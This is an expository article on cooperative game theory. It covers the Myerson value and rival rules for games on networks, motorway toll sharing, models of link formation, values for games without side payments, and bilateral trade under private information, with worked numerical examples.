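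Component efficiency ensures that no component as a whole gets less than it earns, but a smaller group may still do better by rearranging its links. In another of Jackson's examples, one link produces 1.25, two links produce 2 and three links produce nothing. With two links, the Myerson value gives 1 to the player in the middle and ½ to each of the others. Those two could drop their links, form one with each other and get 0.625 each.

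The worth in this example depends on the links as well as the players, so a characteristic function cannot describe it. In Myerson's model, three connected players produce the same amount with two links or three, even if links are expensive to maintain or a direct link saves time. In 1996, Jackson and Asher Wolinsky extended the Myerson value to games in which each network has its own worth.

Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu (2025), in *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis*, likewise assign worths to sets of links, and they show that the Myerson value is a special case of their rule. In tests on seven artificial supply networks, removing the three firms with the highest values destroyed an average of 93.4% of the value of the goods supplied, compared with 88.1% for the three firms with the most links. However, the rule does not always satisfy component efficiency. In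 one of their examples, a network of three links is worth 3² = 9, and two firms linked only to each other get 3 between them, although their link alone is worth 1.

### Groups that stay apart

If the network has more than one component, the Myerson value may distribute less than all the players could earn together. In the water game, if only A and B are linked, they get 5 each and C gets 0, although all three towns could save 20 together.

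If C cannot deal with the other towns, the towns cannot gain the extra 10 and the Myerson payoffs need no correction. But the links may show only which towns are used to working together, and a regional authority might still bring all three into one plant. The towns would then have another 10 to divide. Sharing it equally gives payoffs of about (8.3, 8.3, 3.3), and sharing it in proportion to the Myerson payoffs gives (10, 10, 0).

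Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, study methods that turn any rule of this kind into one that distributes everything. One condition is that the new rule must treat players alike if the original rule did. They show that, with a few more conditions, only equal and proportional sharing remain, depending on the exact conditions. René van den Brink and colleagues had applied equal sharing to the Myerson value in 2012. Equal sharing preserves fairness because the players at both ends of a link receive the same extra payment. Proportional sharing does not, and in the water game it gives C none of the extra 10, although the towns cannot save that amount without C.

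### The core, and two rival rules

A superadditive game remains superadditive when a network restricts it, because two groups that merge keep all their links and may gain new ones between them. Convexity, which guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core, can be lost. Casajus and Kohl show this with four players in a ring, where players 1 and 4 each have links to players 2 and 3. A group of two or more is worth the square of its size, and a single player is worth nothing. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without a link between them, so player 1 adds 9 by connecting them. But if player 4 has already connected them, player 1 raises the worth only from 9 to 16, a gain of 7. Anne van den Nouweland and Peter Borm proved in 1991 that a network keeps every convex game convex exactly when all the players on any ring also have direct links to one another. Networks without rings meet this condition.

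The 300 game is not convex, and with links 1–2 and 1–3 its Myerson value of (200, 50, 50) is outside the core of the restricted game. Players 1 and 2 together get 250, but could earn 300 without player 3. The only division in the core is (300, 0, 0). Although the original 300 game has an empty core, restricting any superadditive game to a network without rings gives a game with a nonempty core.

In *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*, Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008) designed a rule for networks without cycles that always gives a division in the core if the game is superadditive. The rule places one player at the top of a hierarchy, with that player's neighbours directly below, their other neighbours below them, and so on. Each player gets the worth of the group made up of themselves and everyone below them, minus the worth of each branch directly below them. The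 final division is the average of the results with each player at the top.

With player 1 at the top of the network worth 300, players 2 and 3 are separate branches worth 0, so player 1 gets 300. With player 2 at the top, player 1 is in the middle and player 3 is at the bottom. Player 3 gets 0, player 1 gets the 300 earned with player 3, and player 2 adds nothing and gets 0. The payoffs are the same with player 3 at the top, so the average over the three cases is (300, 0, 0).

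Herings and colleagues prove that theirs is the only rule on these networks that satisfies component efficiency and a different version of fairness. Cutting a link splits a component in two, and this version requires the average loss per member to be the same in both parts. Myerson's version requires equal losses only for the two players at the ends of the link.

The position value, which Borm, Owen and Stef Tijs studied in 1992, treats the links as players and splits each link's Shapley value equally between the two people it joins. In the 300 network, the two links get 150 each, so player 1 gets 150 and the others get 75 each.

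On a network without cycles, all three rules can be calculated by breaking the restricted game into carrier games and dividing each piece among its members. The Myerson value divides each piece equally, while the position value divides it in proportion to each member's number of links to other members. The average tree solution divides it in proportion to the number of players who reach the group through each member, counting the member too.

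| Rule | 300 game with links 1–2 and 1–3 | Glove sale through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson value | (200, 50, 50) | ⅓ for each player |
| Position value | (150, 75, 75) | ½ for the agent, ¼ for each owner |
| Average tree solution | (300, 0, 0) | ⅓ for each player |

The middleman's payoff is highest under the average tree solution in the 300 game, where players 2 and 3 compete for the same partner, but under the position value in the glove sale, where every player is indispensable. The position value gives players more for having more links even when the other players are just as necessary, which seems hard to justify in the glove sale.

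### Sharing motorway tolls

Drivers on a motorway often pay once for a trip over sections that different companies run, and the companies must divide the toll. In 2024, Hao Wu, van den Brink and Arantza Estévez-Fernández modelled this as a game with the sections as players. A group of sections earns the tolls from all trips that stay within it.

Every trip covers consecutive sections, so a group of sections split into separate stretches earns only the sum of what the stretches earn. The game is therefore already a graph-restricted game on a line, and its Shapley and Myerson values are the same. Each trip's toll is a carrier game whose members are the sections the driver uses, so this value splits each toll equally among those sections. Wu and colleagues also restated Myerson's two requirements for motorways. If the connection between two neighbouring sections closes, both must lose the same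 amount, and a stretch with no traffic to or from the rest of the road must keep its own tolls. Equal sharing of each toll is the only method that meets both requirements.

*Highway toll allocation problem revisited* (Soto-Rodríguez, Casas-Méndez and Saavedra-Nieves, 2025) compares equal sharing with the average tree solution and a third method. Suppose a road has three sections. Trips over only sections 1 and 2 bring in 1 in tolls, and trips over all three also bring in 1. Equal sharing gives the sections (5/6, 5/6, 1/3), and the average tree solution gives (2/3, 1, 1/3). Under the average tree solution, section 2 gets two-thirds of the toll from the shorter trips because it represents section 3 as well as itself.

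The effect is much larger on the AP68 motorway from Bilbao to Zaragoza, which has 22 sections. Using traffic data from earlier studies, Soto-Rodríguez and colleagues divided about €344,000 in tolls:

| Section | Equal sharing of each toll | Average tree solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Bilbao–Arrigorriaga | €30,429 (8.8%) | €10,331 (3.0%) |
| 5, Ziorraga–Altube | €26,391 (7.7%) | €53,338 (15.5%) |
| 7, Subijana–AP1 junction | €14,177 (4.1%) | €42,879 (12.5%) |
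| 17, Alfaro–AP15 junction | €8,699 (2.5%) | €7,196 (2.1%) |

The most popular trip runs from the start of section 1 to the end of section 5. Under equal sharing, each section gets a fifth of the toll. Under the average tree solution, section 5 represents itself and the 17 sections beyond it, so it gets 18/22 of the toll, or 82%, and the other four get 1/22 each. Soto-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this method reflects features of the traffic that equal sharing misses, such as the heavy use of the Altube exit. But a company running one of the first four sections could reasonably object, because the 17 sections beyond Altube carry none of these drivers.

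Both divisions are in the core, which in this game means that every group of sections gets at least the tolls from trips within it. The third method lets each section keep the tolls from trips on that section alone, and divides the rest among the sections in proportion to the tolls from longer trips that use each one. It spread the AP68 money most evenly, but its division can be outside the core. In an example with five sections, the first two together get 7.32, although trips within those two bring in 7.50.

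*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (Shan and Chu, 2026) extends equal sharing to networks with branches and rings. It also lets the shares depend on the length of each section, and divides fixed surcharges separately. Suppose trips over sections 1 and 2 bring in 60 and trips over sections 2 and 3 bring in 30. Equal sharing gives the three sections 30, 45 and 15, respectively. If section 2 is twice as long as each of the others, sharing by length gives them 20, 60 and 10.

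Rings cause a further difficulty, because the points where drivers enter and leave the network no longer determine which sections they use. Suppose 100 drivers pay €1 each to travel between two towns and can choose a northern or a southern road, each run by a different company. If half take each road, each company gets €50. If 80 take the northern road, its company gets €80 and the other gets €20, although total revenue and the numbers entering and leaving are the same. Shan and Chu give a similar example. To divide the money, the companies also need to know how much traffic used each section. These totals are enough if the toll for a trip is the sum of the charges for its sections.

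Working out what each group of sections is worth requires records of the routes, not just a communication graph. If the northern road closes, the southern one still connects the towns, but the tolls from the northern route are lost. The game therefore gives a group of sections only the revenue from recorded routes that lie entirely within it.

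## Predicting which links the players will form

The Myerson value gives the players' payoffs in any network, but players often choose the network themselves with those payoffs in mind. In the 300 game, a single link gives its two players 150 each, two links give the middle player 200 and the others 50 each, and three links give everyone 100. To predict which network will form, a modeller must also specify how the players form links and how far ahead they look, because they form all three links under one set of rules and only one under another.

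### Naming partners all at once

Myerson's 1991 textbook describes a procedure in which all players simultaneously name those they are willing to link with. A link forms when two players name each other, and each player then receives their Myerson value in the resulting network.

In a superadditive game, a player never loses by adding a name to their list. Nothing changes unless the other player names them back, in which case a link forms, and gaining a link never lowers a player's payoff. In the 300 game, each new link raises the payoff of both players it connects by 50 or 150. Each player therefore names both others, all three links form, and each gets 100.

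Two players could do better by leaving out the third. Suppose players 1 and 2 name each other and player 3 names them both. Their payoffs then depend on whether they name player 3:

| | Player 2 names 3 | Player 2 leaves 3 out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names 3 | 100, 100 | 200, 50 |
| Player 1 leaves 3 out | 50, 200 | 150, 150 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer 150 to 100, but each gains by naming player 3 whatever the other does.

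The complete network is not the only Nash equilibrium. If nobody names anybody, nobody has a reason to change, because no player can create a link alone. Slikker and van den Nouweland (1997) report in *A One-Stage Model of Link Formation and Payoff Division* that Bhaskar Dutta, Anne van den Nouweland and Stef Tijs showed in 1996 that every network can result from a Nash equilibrium of this procedure. Dutta and his coauthors then ruled out lists that are never better than some other list and sometimes worse, and every remaining equilibrium gives the same payoffs as the complete network. The same holds if groups may change their lists together, provided that their members would keep to the new agreement. Players 1 and 2 would not keep an agreement to exclude player 3, because each could gain 50 by breaking it.

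### Forming links one at a time

In *Endogenous formation of links between players and of coalitions* (1988), Robert Aumann and Myerson let the players form links one at a time and in public. As Feinberg describes the rules in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable* (1998), pairs get the chance to link in a fixed order, and a link forms if both players agree. Nobody can remove a link later. The list of pairs repeats until a full round passes without a new link, and the players then receive the Myerson value.

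To find out what the players will do in the 300 game, reason backwards:

1. Suppose the links 1–2 and 1–3 exist. Players 2 and 3 have 50 each and would have 100 each if they linked. No further link could follow, so they link, and everyone ends with 100.
2. Suppose only the link 1–2 exists. If player 1 also links with player 3, player 1's payoff rises from 150 to 200. But players 2 and 3 would then link, by step 1, and player 1 would end with 100. Player 1 therefore refuses player 3, and player 2 does the same.
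3. Suppose there are no links. A pair that links now will keep 150 each, by step 2, and no player can end with more than that. One pair links and the game stops.

The final payoffs are 150, 150 and 0. Who is left out depends on the order of the offers and the players' expectations. Player 1 can now safely exclude player 3, unlike when everyone named partners at once, because player 2 can see and respond to any link that player 1 forms.

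In the 300 game, the players lose nothing by stopping early, since two players earn as much as three. In the example that opens Aumann and Myerson's paper, any two players can earn 60 and all three can earn 72. A linked pair gets 30 each. If one of them linked with the third player, that player would get 44 and the others 14 each, but those two would then link with each other, and everyone would get 24. So the pair stops at 30 each, and the players together earn 12 less than they could.

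The pair could offer the third player 4 and split the remaining 68. Aumann and Myerson think they would not risk it, because once the third player joins the talks, anything can happen. The core is empty, since satisfying every pair would take 90 and only 72 is available, so under any division some pair could do better on its own. At (34, 34, 4), for instance, player 3 could offer player 1 40 to form a coalition without player 2 and still keep 20.

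Aumann and Myerson also asked whether players in a voting game, where each group either wins or loses, could stop at a network in which some players are connected only through others. Feinberg found such a case in a parliament of 19 seats. Eight parties hold 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 1 seats, and a government needs 12. In this network, five of the parties have slightly more power than they would if all the parties were linked. The largest has 29.3% instead of 29.0%. The other three have less power than they would if all were linked, but they already have links to one another, so any new link needs the consent of one of the five. A new link would at first benefit both parties it connects, but Feinberg proves that further links would follow until every party had the same power as in the complete network. The five therefore refuse any new link, whatever the order of the offers. It remains open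 whether parties that start without any links could arrive at such a network.

### Stable networks that waste money

Players may not look this far ahead, and they can often drop links as well as form them. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) uses a simpler test. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by dropping a link and no two unlinked players could form a link that benefits at least one of them without hurting the other. In the 300 game, only the complete network is pairwise stable. With one link, players 1 and 3 would each gain 50 by linking, and the test does not account for what player 2 would do next.

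The test assumes short-sighted players, so it suits large networks in which nobody can work out the consequences of each link. Aumann and Myerson's backward reasoning is more convincing when there are only a few partners and they know each other's options.

An efficient network is one with the largest total. Jackson and Wolinsky asked whether some payment rule could always make such a network stable. Their example, scaled to the 300 game, shows why this can be impossible. Suppose one link earns 300. A second link brings in the third player and raises the total to 330. A third link adds nothing and costs 30 to maintain, so the complete network earns 300. Suppose also that the rule is component efficient and treats players in the same position alike.

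- With one link, the linked players get 150 each. With three links, everyone gets 100.
- With two links, the player in the middle must get at least 150, or that player would drop a link.
- This leaves at most 180 for the other two, or 90 each. They would get 100 each by linking, so they link, and the total falls from 330 to 300.

No rule that meets these two conditions can make the two-link network stable. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that with three or more players, for every such rule there is a game in which no efficient network is stable.

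If all three players, linked or not, always shared the total equally, the conflict would disappear. Each would get 110 with two links and 100 with one or three, so all would want the efficient network. But equal sharing has the same drawback as Jackson's rule, because a linked pair would have to pay a player who has no links.

Side payments can lead players to form wasteful links. Jackson and Wolinsky study people who benefit from being in contact, directly or through others. Suppose direct contact is worth 60 to each person, contact through one intermediary is worth 30, and each link costs both of its people 36. Three people get the highest total benefit from two links, but the person in the middle bears the cost of two links while the others bear the cost of one. Under Myerson's fairness condition, each of the other two pays the middle person 10. They can end these payments by linking to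 each other, which leaves each of them 4 better off but lowers the group's total from 156 to 144. Without side payments, each would lose 6 by adding that link.

| Network | Total | Middle person | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two links, no payments | 156 | 48 | 54 |
| Two links, with payments | 156 | 68 | 44 |
| Three links | 144 | 48 | 48 |

Without payments, the two people at the ends have no reason to link, because linking would lower each one's payoff from 54 to 48. With payments, linking would raise it from 44 to 48, so they form a third link to avoid the middle person's charge, and the group loses 12. This happens when a link costs between 30 and 40. If it costs between 40 and 60, a third link isn't worth its cost, and the efficient network is stable with payments too.

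### Paying for links

In the last example, a fixed rule set the payments. *The formation of networks with transfers among players* (Bloch and Jackson, 2007) instead lets players offer or demand money as they form links. If a link benefits one player more than it hurts the other, as the drain did for the farmers, a payment between the two is enough for them to form it.

Payments between the two players forming a link do not help when the benefit goes to a third player. Suppose a link between players 2 and 3 would cost each of them 5 and give player 1 a gain of 30. If player 1 can pay only for their own links, this link never forms, and the three miss a net gain of 20. If player 1 can also subsidize links between other players, paying players 2 and 3 a little over 5 each is enough for the link to form.

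In an earlier version of the paper, Bloch and Jackson (2004) give conditions under which payments can support an efficient network in equilibrium. When players may pay for any link, it is sufficient that payoffs satisfy a convexity condition. Roughly, losing several links at once must reduce a player's payoff by at least as much as the sum of the losses from removing each link separately. When players may pay only for their own links, the result also requires that links never benefit outsiders. Otherwise, in many settings, every equilibrium network is inefficient.

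These conditions ensure that no single player wants to abandon the efficient network, but two players may still agree to add a link that harms a third. In the game where two links earn 330, the Myerson value gives the middle player, player 1, 210 and the others 60 each. If players 2 and 3 link, all three get 100 each. Player 1 could pay them 40 each not to link and keep 130, but player 1 can get 150 by dropping one of them. Satisfying all three players would take 150 + 100 + 100 = 350, more than the 330 the network earns, so side payments cannot make it stable.

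Now suppose that two links earn 360. The Myerson value is (220, 70, 70), and players 2 and 3 still want to link. This time player 1 can pay them 32 each to refrain, which gives (156, 102, 102), and nobody gains by adding or dropping a link. The payment must depend on the whole network, because if player 1 owed 32 for each link regardless of the other links, players 2 and 3 could take the money, link with each other anyway and end with 132 each. Bloch and Jackson therefore distinguish payments that depend on the whole network from payments for a single link, and treat payments to refrain from linking as a further option.

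Slikker and van den Nouweland let the players settle links and payments in a single step. Each player states how much they claim for each link they are willing to form. If the claims in a connected group add up to more than the group is worth, the group breaks up and its members get nothing. The three links of the 300 game cannot all form in equilibrium if anyone claims money for them. If player 1 claims 50 for the link with player 2, for example, player 2 can drop that link, stay connected through player 3, and claim the 50 there instead. The total claimed doesn't change, so the group holds together and player 2 gains 50.

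### Bargaining procedures behind the Myerson value

Most of these predictions assume that the players receive the Myerson value once their links are in place. In *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*, Navarro and Perea describe a procedure in which players reach that division themselves by bargaining only in pairs.

The linked pairs negotiate one after another over the difference between their two payoffs. Both players first bid a price, and the higher bidder proposes a difference. If the other player accepts, the next pair begins. If they refuse, the proposer pays the price, the pair loses its link, and bargaining starts again in the remaining network. Once all the pairs have agreed, their differences and the total to be shared determine everyone's payoff.

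Suppose any two players can earn 60 and all three can earn 150, with links 1–2 and 1–3. The Myerson value is (70, 40, 40). Players 1 and 2 have agreed that player 1 should get 30 more than player 2, and players 1 and 3 go next. Without their link, player 1 would get 30 and player 3 would get 0, so each gains 40 from keeping it. In equilibrium both bid 40. Whoever proposes must then leave the other at least 40 better off than without the link, since the other could refuse and collect the price. The proposer therefore proposes a difference of 30, which gives the other exactly 40 more and leads to (70, 40, 40). Nobody refuses, so nobody pays the price.

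Navarro and Perea prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome, but only for networks without rings and for strictly convex games, so the proof does not cover the 300 game. They also describe a procedure that Suresh Mutuswami, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein published in 2001, in which all the players bid for the right to propose. The winner proposes a group, a network for it and a division of the payoff, so the players also settle the links by bargaining. A proposer whose offer fails must leave the game, whereas in Navarro and Perea's procedure the proposer loses only one link.

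### Parties that choose their neighbours

The policies that political parties choose affect who will work with them. In *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026), parties pick positions between 0 and 1, and voters, spread evenly along the same line, support the nearest party. Seats are proportional to votes. Two parties are linked if their positions are at most d apart, where d is less than ½. Each party tries to maximize its Myerson value in the resulting voting game, in which a connected group with a majority is worth 1.

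With two parties, both choose the centre, as in the standard theory of vote-maximizing parties. With three parties, Kishishita looks for equilibria in which one party is at the centre and the others are equally far from it on either side. No party has a majority alone and any two have one together, so this is the 300 game with a prize of 1. The two outer parties must be close enough to link with each other. If d is 0.2 and they stand at 0.3 and 0.7, each can link only with the party in the middle and gets at most ⅙ (50 in the 300 game). By moving to the centre, either could link with both of the others and get ⅓ (100 in the 300 game). In this example, the outer parties can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, as long as they are equally far from the centre.

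In the main result, which concerns four parties, vote-maximizing parties would settle in pairs at ¼ and ¾. When power depends on links, the only symmetric equilibrium places two parties at (1 − d)/2 and two at (1 + d)/2, so the pairs are exactly d apart. If d is 0.2, they stand at 0.4 and 0.6. At ¼ and ¾, each pair would have half the seats and could not form links with the other pair. A party that moved slightly towards the centre would give its own pair a majority and raise its power from ¼ to ½. If the pairs were closer together than d, a party could move outwards to win more votes without losing any links.

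As d shrinks and parties find it harder to work with distant rivals, they move towards the centre, because a party that stays far out risks losing its partners.

Kishishita also considers two extreme parties fixed at 0 and 1. In every symmetric equilibrium, the two mainstream parties stand close enough to link with each other but too far from the extremes to link with them, and each mainstream party gets ½. This resembles the long exclusion of the Sweden Democrats from government cooperation, except that in the model the mainstream parties exclude the extremes through the positions they choose.

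The model has not been solved for five or more parties, and it does not let parties refuse a link with a close neighbour. In the three-party case, two parties that shut out the third would get ½ each instead of ⅓. Players 1 and 2 stop at a single link in Aumann and Myerson's model for this reason.

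## What to do when the assumptions about payment fail

In the games so far, players could pay one another, a dollar meant the same to each of them, everyone knew what a deal was worth, and signed agreements held. Theorists have a different remedy for each of three cases: players value money differently, they hide what a deal is worth to them, or offers of payment are part of the game.

### When a dollar means different things to different players

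Kaneko and Wooders recommend a game without side payments whenever people's incomes noticeably affect what they are willing to pay. Such a game gives each coalition S a set V(S) of the payoff lists its members can achieve, instead of a single worth. In *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, Aumann (1983) assumes that V(S) contains the average of any lists in it, because the members can draw lots. He also assumes that it contains any list that gives somebody less and nobody more than a list already in it.

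When the two people share 30 dollars, person 1's payoff is the number of dollars she receives, and person 2's is the square root of the number he receives. V({1, 2}) therefore consists of the payoffs with x₁ + x₂² ≤ 30, together with anything worse. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

In 1969 Shapley proposed a way to apply his value to such games:

1. Give each player i a positive weight λᵢ.
2. For each coalition, find the largest weighted total its members can reach, v(S) = max Σ λᵢxᵢ. This is an ordinary game with transferable utility.
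3. Take its Shapley value and divide each player's share by that player's weight.
4. If the players can reach these payoffs without transfers, accept them. Otherwise try other weights.

Suppose the first person has weight 1 and the second has weight w. With two players, the Shapley value splits the weighted total equally.

| Weight w | Largest weighted total | Payoffs after dividing by the weights | Dollars needed |
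|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.25 | 15.1 and 15.1 | 244 |
| 4 | 34 | 17 and 4.25 | 35.1 |
| 6.32 | 40 | 20 and 3.16 | 30 |
| 8 | 46 | 23 and 2.88 | 31.3 |

Only a weight of about 6.32 on the second person's utility gives payoffs that can be reached by dividing the 30 dollars. The first person gets 20 dollars and the second gets 10, which gives the second a utility of √10, or about 3.16. At that point, an extra unit of the second person's utility costs about 6.32 dollars, so the weight is the exchange rate between utility and dollars at the solution. Aumann compares the weights to prices in a competitive market.

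With two players, the method always gives Nash's bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains. The second person gets the smaller sum because their square-root utility makes them averse to risk, so they have more to fear from a breakdown in the talks.

An example in Aumann's paper shows that allowing side payments can change how players divide the total even when it doesn't increase that total. Two players can reach any payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8. If their utilities are weighted by 1 and 2, the maximum weighted total is 8. An equal split gives each player a weighted payoff of 4, so the actual payoffs are (4, 2). If the players could also transfer utility one for one, they would split the total of 6 equally, and player 1 would get 3 instead of 4.

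Aumann proved that Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms combining those for the Shapley value with those for Nash's solution. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a solution remain a solution when the players lose options they were not going to use. Aumann concedes that this axiom is unconvincing if the value is an average of possible outcomes, since removing some outcomes can change the average, but he finds it compelling if the value is a compromise that a group or an arbitrator settles on. He gives the example of a committee of eminent theorists that chose one of three speakers after a long discussion. When he remembered that one of the other two could not have come anyway and suggested reopening the question, the rest of the committee thought he was joking.

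Without this axiom, other methods also satisfy the list, but each of them can select only from the solutions that Shapley's method allows.

### Roth's three players

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, gave examples in which the method leads to results he called "highly counter-intuitive". In the best known, any two of three players can make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Scaled to a total of 100, one version has these payoffs:

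| Deal | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The three players together can only choose one of these deals, perhaps by lottery. With equal weights, each pair can get a total of 100, and so can all three players together. This is the 300 game on a smaller scale, so the Shapley value is 33.3 each. The players can achieve this by choosing the first deal with a probability of about 63% and each of the others with about 18.5%, so it is a solution under this method.

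Players 1 and 2 have reason to object, because they can make their own deal without anyone's permission, and it gives each of them 50, more than either could get any other way. Roth argued that rational players would make this deal and leave player 3 with nothing.

The method misses this because it checks only whether all the players together can reach the payoffs. It also credits players 1 and 3 with a total of 100, as though player 3 could pass half of it to player 1, even though player 1 can get at most 10 from their deal.

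The case for equal shares relies on the fear of being left out. Suppose player 3 approaches player 1 first and offers 10. If player 1 refuses in the hope of getting 50 with player 2, player 2 may meanwhile accept a deal with player 3. Player 1 should accept the 10 if the chance of a deal with player 2 is below 20%. If player 3 could offer 49 instead, player 1 should accept unless that chance is at least 98%. Equal shares are plausible when the offer is 49 but not when it is 10, and Shapley's method gives the same answer in both cases.

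Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper*, replied that cooperative solutions in general run into such difficulties, and that the best remedy is to model the bargaining as a non-cooperative game. Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, responded to Roth's example and a similar one by Wayne Shafer, and Roth (1986) answered under the same title. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggested that the truth lay between the two positions.

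### Equal gains from every conference

Harsanyi proposed a different solution in 1963, which also takes into account what smaller groups can reach. Myerson arrived at a closely related rule in 1980 by asking how payoffs should depend on who meets whom. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart (1985) calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties "disappear".

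Myerson models conferences, which are meetings of two or more players, and calls a rule fair if every conference benefits all its members equally. A communication graph is the special case in which every conference has two members. Myerson proved that every game without side payments has exactly one fair rule. If the game is superadditive, the rule also satisfies a stability condition like the one for links.

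For the two people sharing 30 dollars, the only possible conference is between the two of them, and the fair rule requires it to give both the same utility. The first person gets 5 dollars and the second gets 25, since √25 is also 5. Shapley's weights instead give them 20 and 10. The results differ because the fair rule takes the utility scales as given. If the second person's utility were 2√d for d dollars, which implies the same choices even between lotteries, the fair rule would give that person about 20.86 dollars, while Shapley's method would still give 10. The fair rule therefore suits cases where the units of utility are comparable, such as when they are an arbitrator's measure of need.

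For Roth's players, start with the pairs. Players 1 and 2 get 50 each. Players 1 and 3 must gain equally, and player 1 can get only 10, so both get 10 and player 3 gives up the other 80. The same goes for players 2 and 3. Now suppose all three can meet in any combination. By balanced contributions, players 1 and 3 lose the same amount if the other leaves:

x₁ − 50 = x₃ − 10.

Players 1 and 2 are in the same position, so x₁ = x₂, and the payoffs add up to 100. The result is about (46.7, 46.7, 6.7). Player 3 gets far less than a third, but more than nothing, because players 1 and 2 can each use player 3 as a fallback. Player 3's payoff under this rule depends on what player 3 can offer. If that were 49 instead of 10, the same calculation would give about (33.7, 33.7, 32.7).

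Harsanyi's solution, as described in Hart's lecture notes *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, is the point where the same set of weights makes the weighted gains equal and their total as large as possible. In Roth's game, equal weights meet both conditions, so the solution is (46.7, 46.7, 6.7). For the 30 dollars, the weight of 6.32 meets both conditions, since each person's weighted gain is 20, and the solution agrees with Shapley's.

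Hart found that essentially the same axioms lead to either Shapley's or Harsanyi's solution, depending on whether the axioms apply only to the final payoffs or to a list of payoffs for every coalition. He conjectured that Shapley's solution may suit large games better. Economists have used Harsanyi's less, partly because it is harder to calculate.

### When each side hides what a deal is worth

Private information can keep two players from reaching their highest total payoff even if each player's utility rises one for one with money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, calculated the size of this loss.

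A seller values an object at c and a buyer values it at v. Each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object changed hands whenever v exceeded c, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. Suppose some bargaining procedure achieved this without outside money.

1. A buyer with value v would get the object with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower.
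2. A buyer with value 0.61 could act like one with value 0.60, get the object 60% of the time on the same terms, and value it 0.01 more each time. The first buyer must therefore expect to gain at least 0.006 more than the second, or pretending would pay. Adding up such steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
3. By the same reasoning, a seller with value c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
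4. The two together need an average of 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6.

The argument covers every voluntary procedure, however elaborate, because any equilibrium of a bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report their values honestly to a mediator. An outsider could close the gap with a subsidy of 1/6, which equals the whole gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

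∫ d(1 − d) dd from ¼ to 1 = 9/64,

where d is the difference between the two values and 1 − d is its probability density. This is about 84% of 1/6. For a pair like this, a characteristic function should use 9/64, because 1/6 counts trades that they cannot arrange.

A simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied achieves this best result. The buyer and seller simultaneously name prices, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55. They miss a gain of 0.2 because each tried to get a better price.

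A fixed price of ½, which both sides may accept or refuse, is even simpler and loses only a little more. They trade when the seller's value is below ½ and the buyer's is above it, for an average gain of 1/8. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed more generally that private information reduces the possible gains by at most half when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, found that the loss under the best procedure shrinks as more traders join the market.

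Myerson and Satterthwaite note that their impossibility result fails if values can take only a few separate levels. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal chances. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case in which trade is worthwhile. But if there is any chance, however small, of values in between, full efficiency is again impossible.

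The result also depends on money having a constant value. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that a buyer and seller can trade efficiently if they are averse enough to risk or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. When the two values are nearly equal, efficiency may require a lottery over who gets the object. In a 2015 version of the paper, the chance of getting the object depends on what each trader reports, which gives them another incentive to report honestly. Income effects make it impossible to sum up a group's prospects in one number, but they can help two people with private information reach a deal.

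### Virtual utility

Under the best procedure for the buyer and seller, they trade as though their values were less favourable than they really are. The buyer's value v becomes v − ⅓(1 − v), and the seller's value c becomes c + ⅓c. They trade exactly when the buyer's adjusted value exceeds the seller's, which means when v − c is above ¼. The adjustment is larger for a buyer with a low value because more buyers have higher values and could gain by pretending to have that low value.

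Myerson generalised these adjusted values into virtual utility. Each possible state of a player's private knowledge is called a type. Suppose a player may be type A or type B, and only type B is tempted to pose as A. If the players can make side payments, A's virtual utility from an outcome is

u_A − (α/p_A)(u_B − u_A),

where u_A and u_B are the two types' real utilities from that outcome, p_A is the probability of type A, and α measures how costly it is to keep B honest. B's virtual utility is the same as B's real utility.

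For example, a buyer values a painting at 60 or 100, with equal probability, and the seller values it at 50. If α is ¼, a buyer who values it at 60 counts as valuing it at 60 − ½ × 40 = 40. An efficient plan with this α leaves the painting with the seller when the buyer's value is 60, although a sale would bring a real gain of 10. The price in that sale could be at most 60, and a buyer who values the painting at 100 could then pay the same price by claiming to value it at 60.

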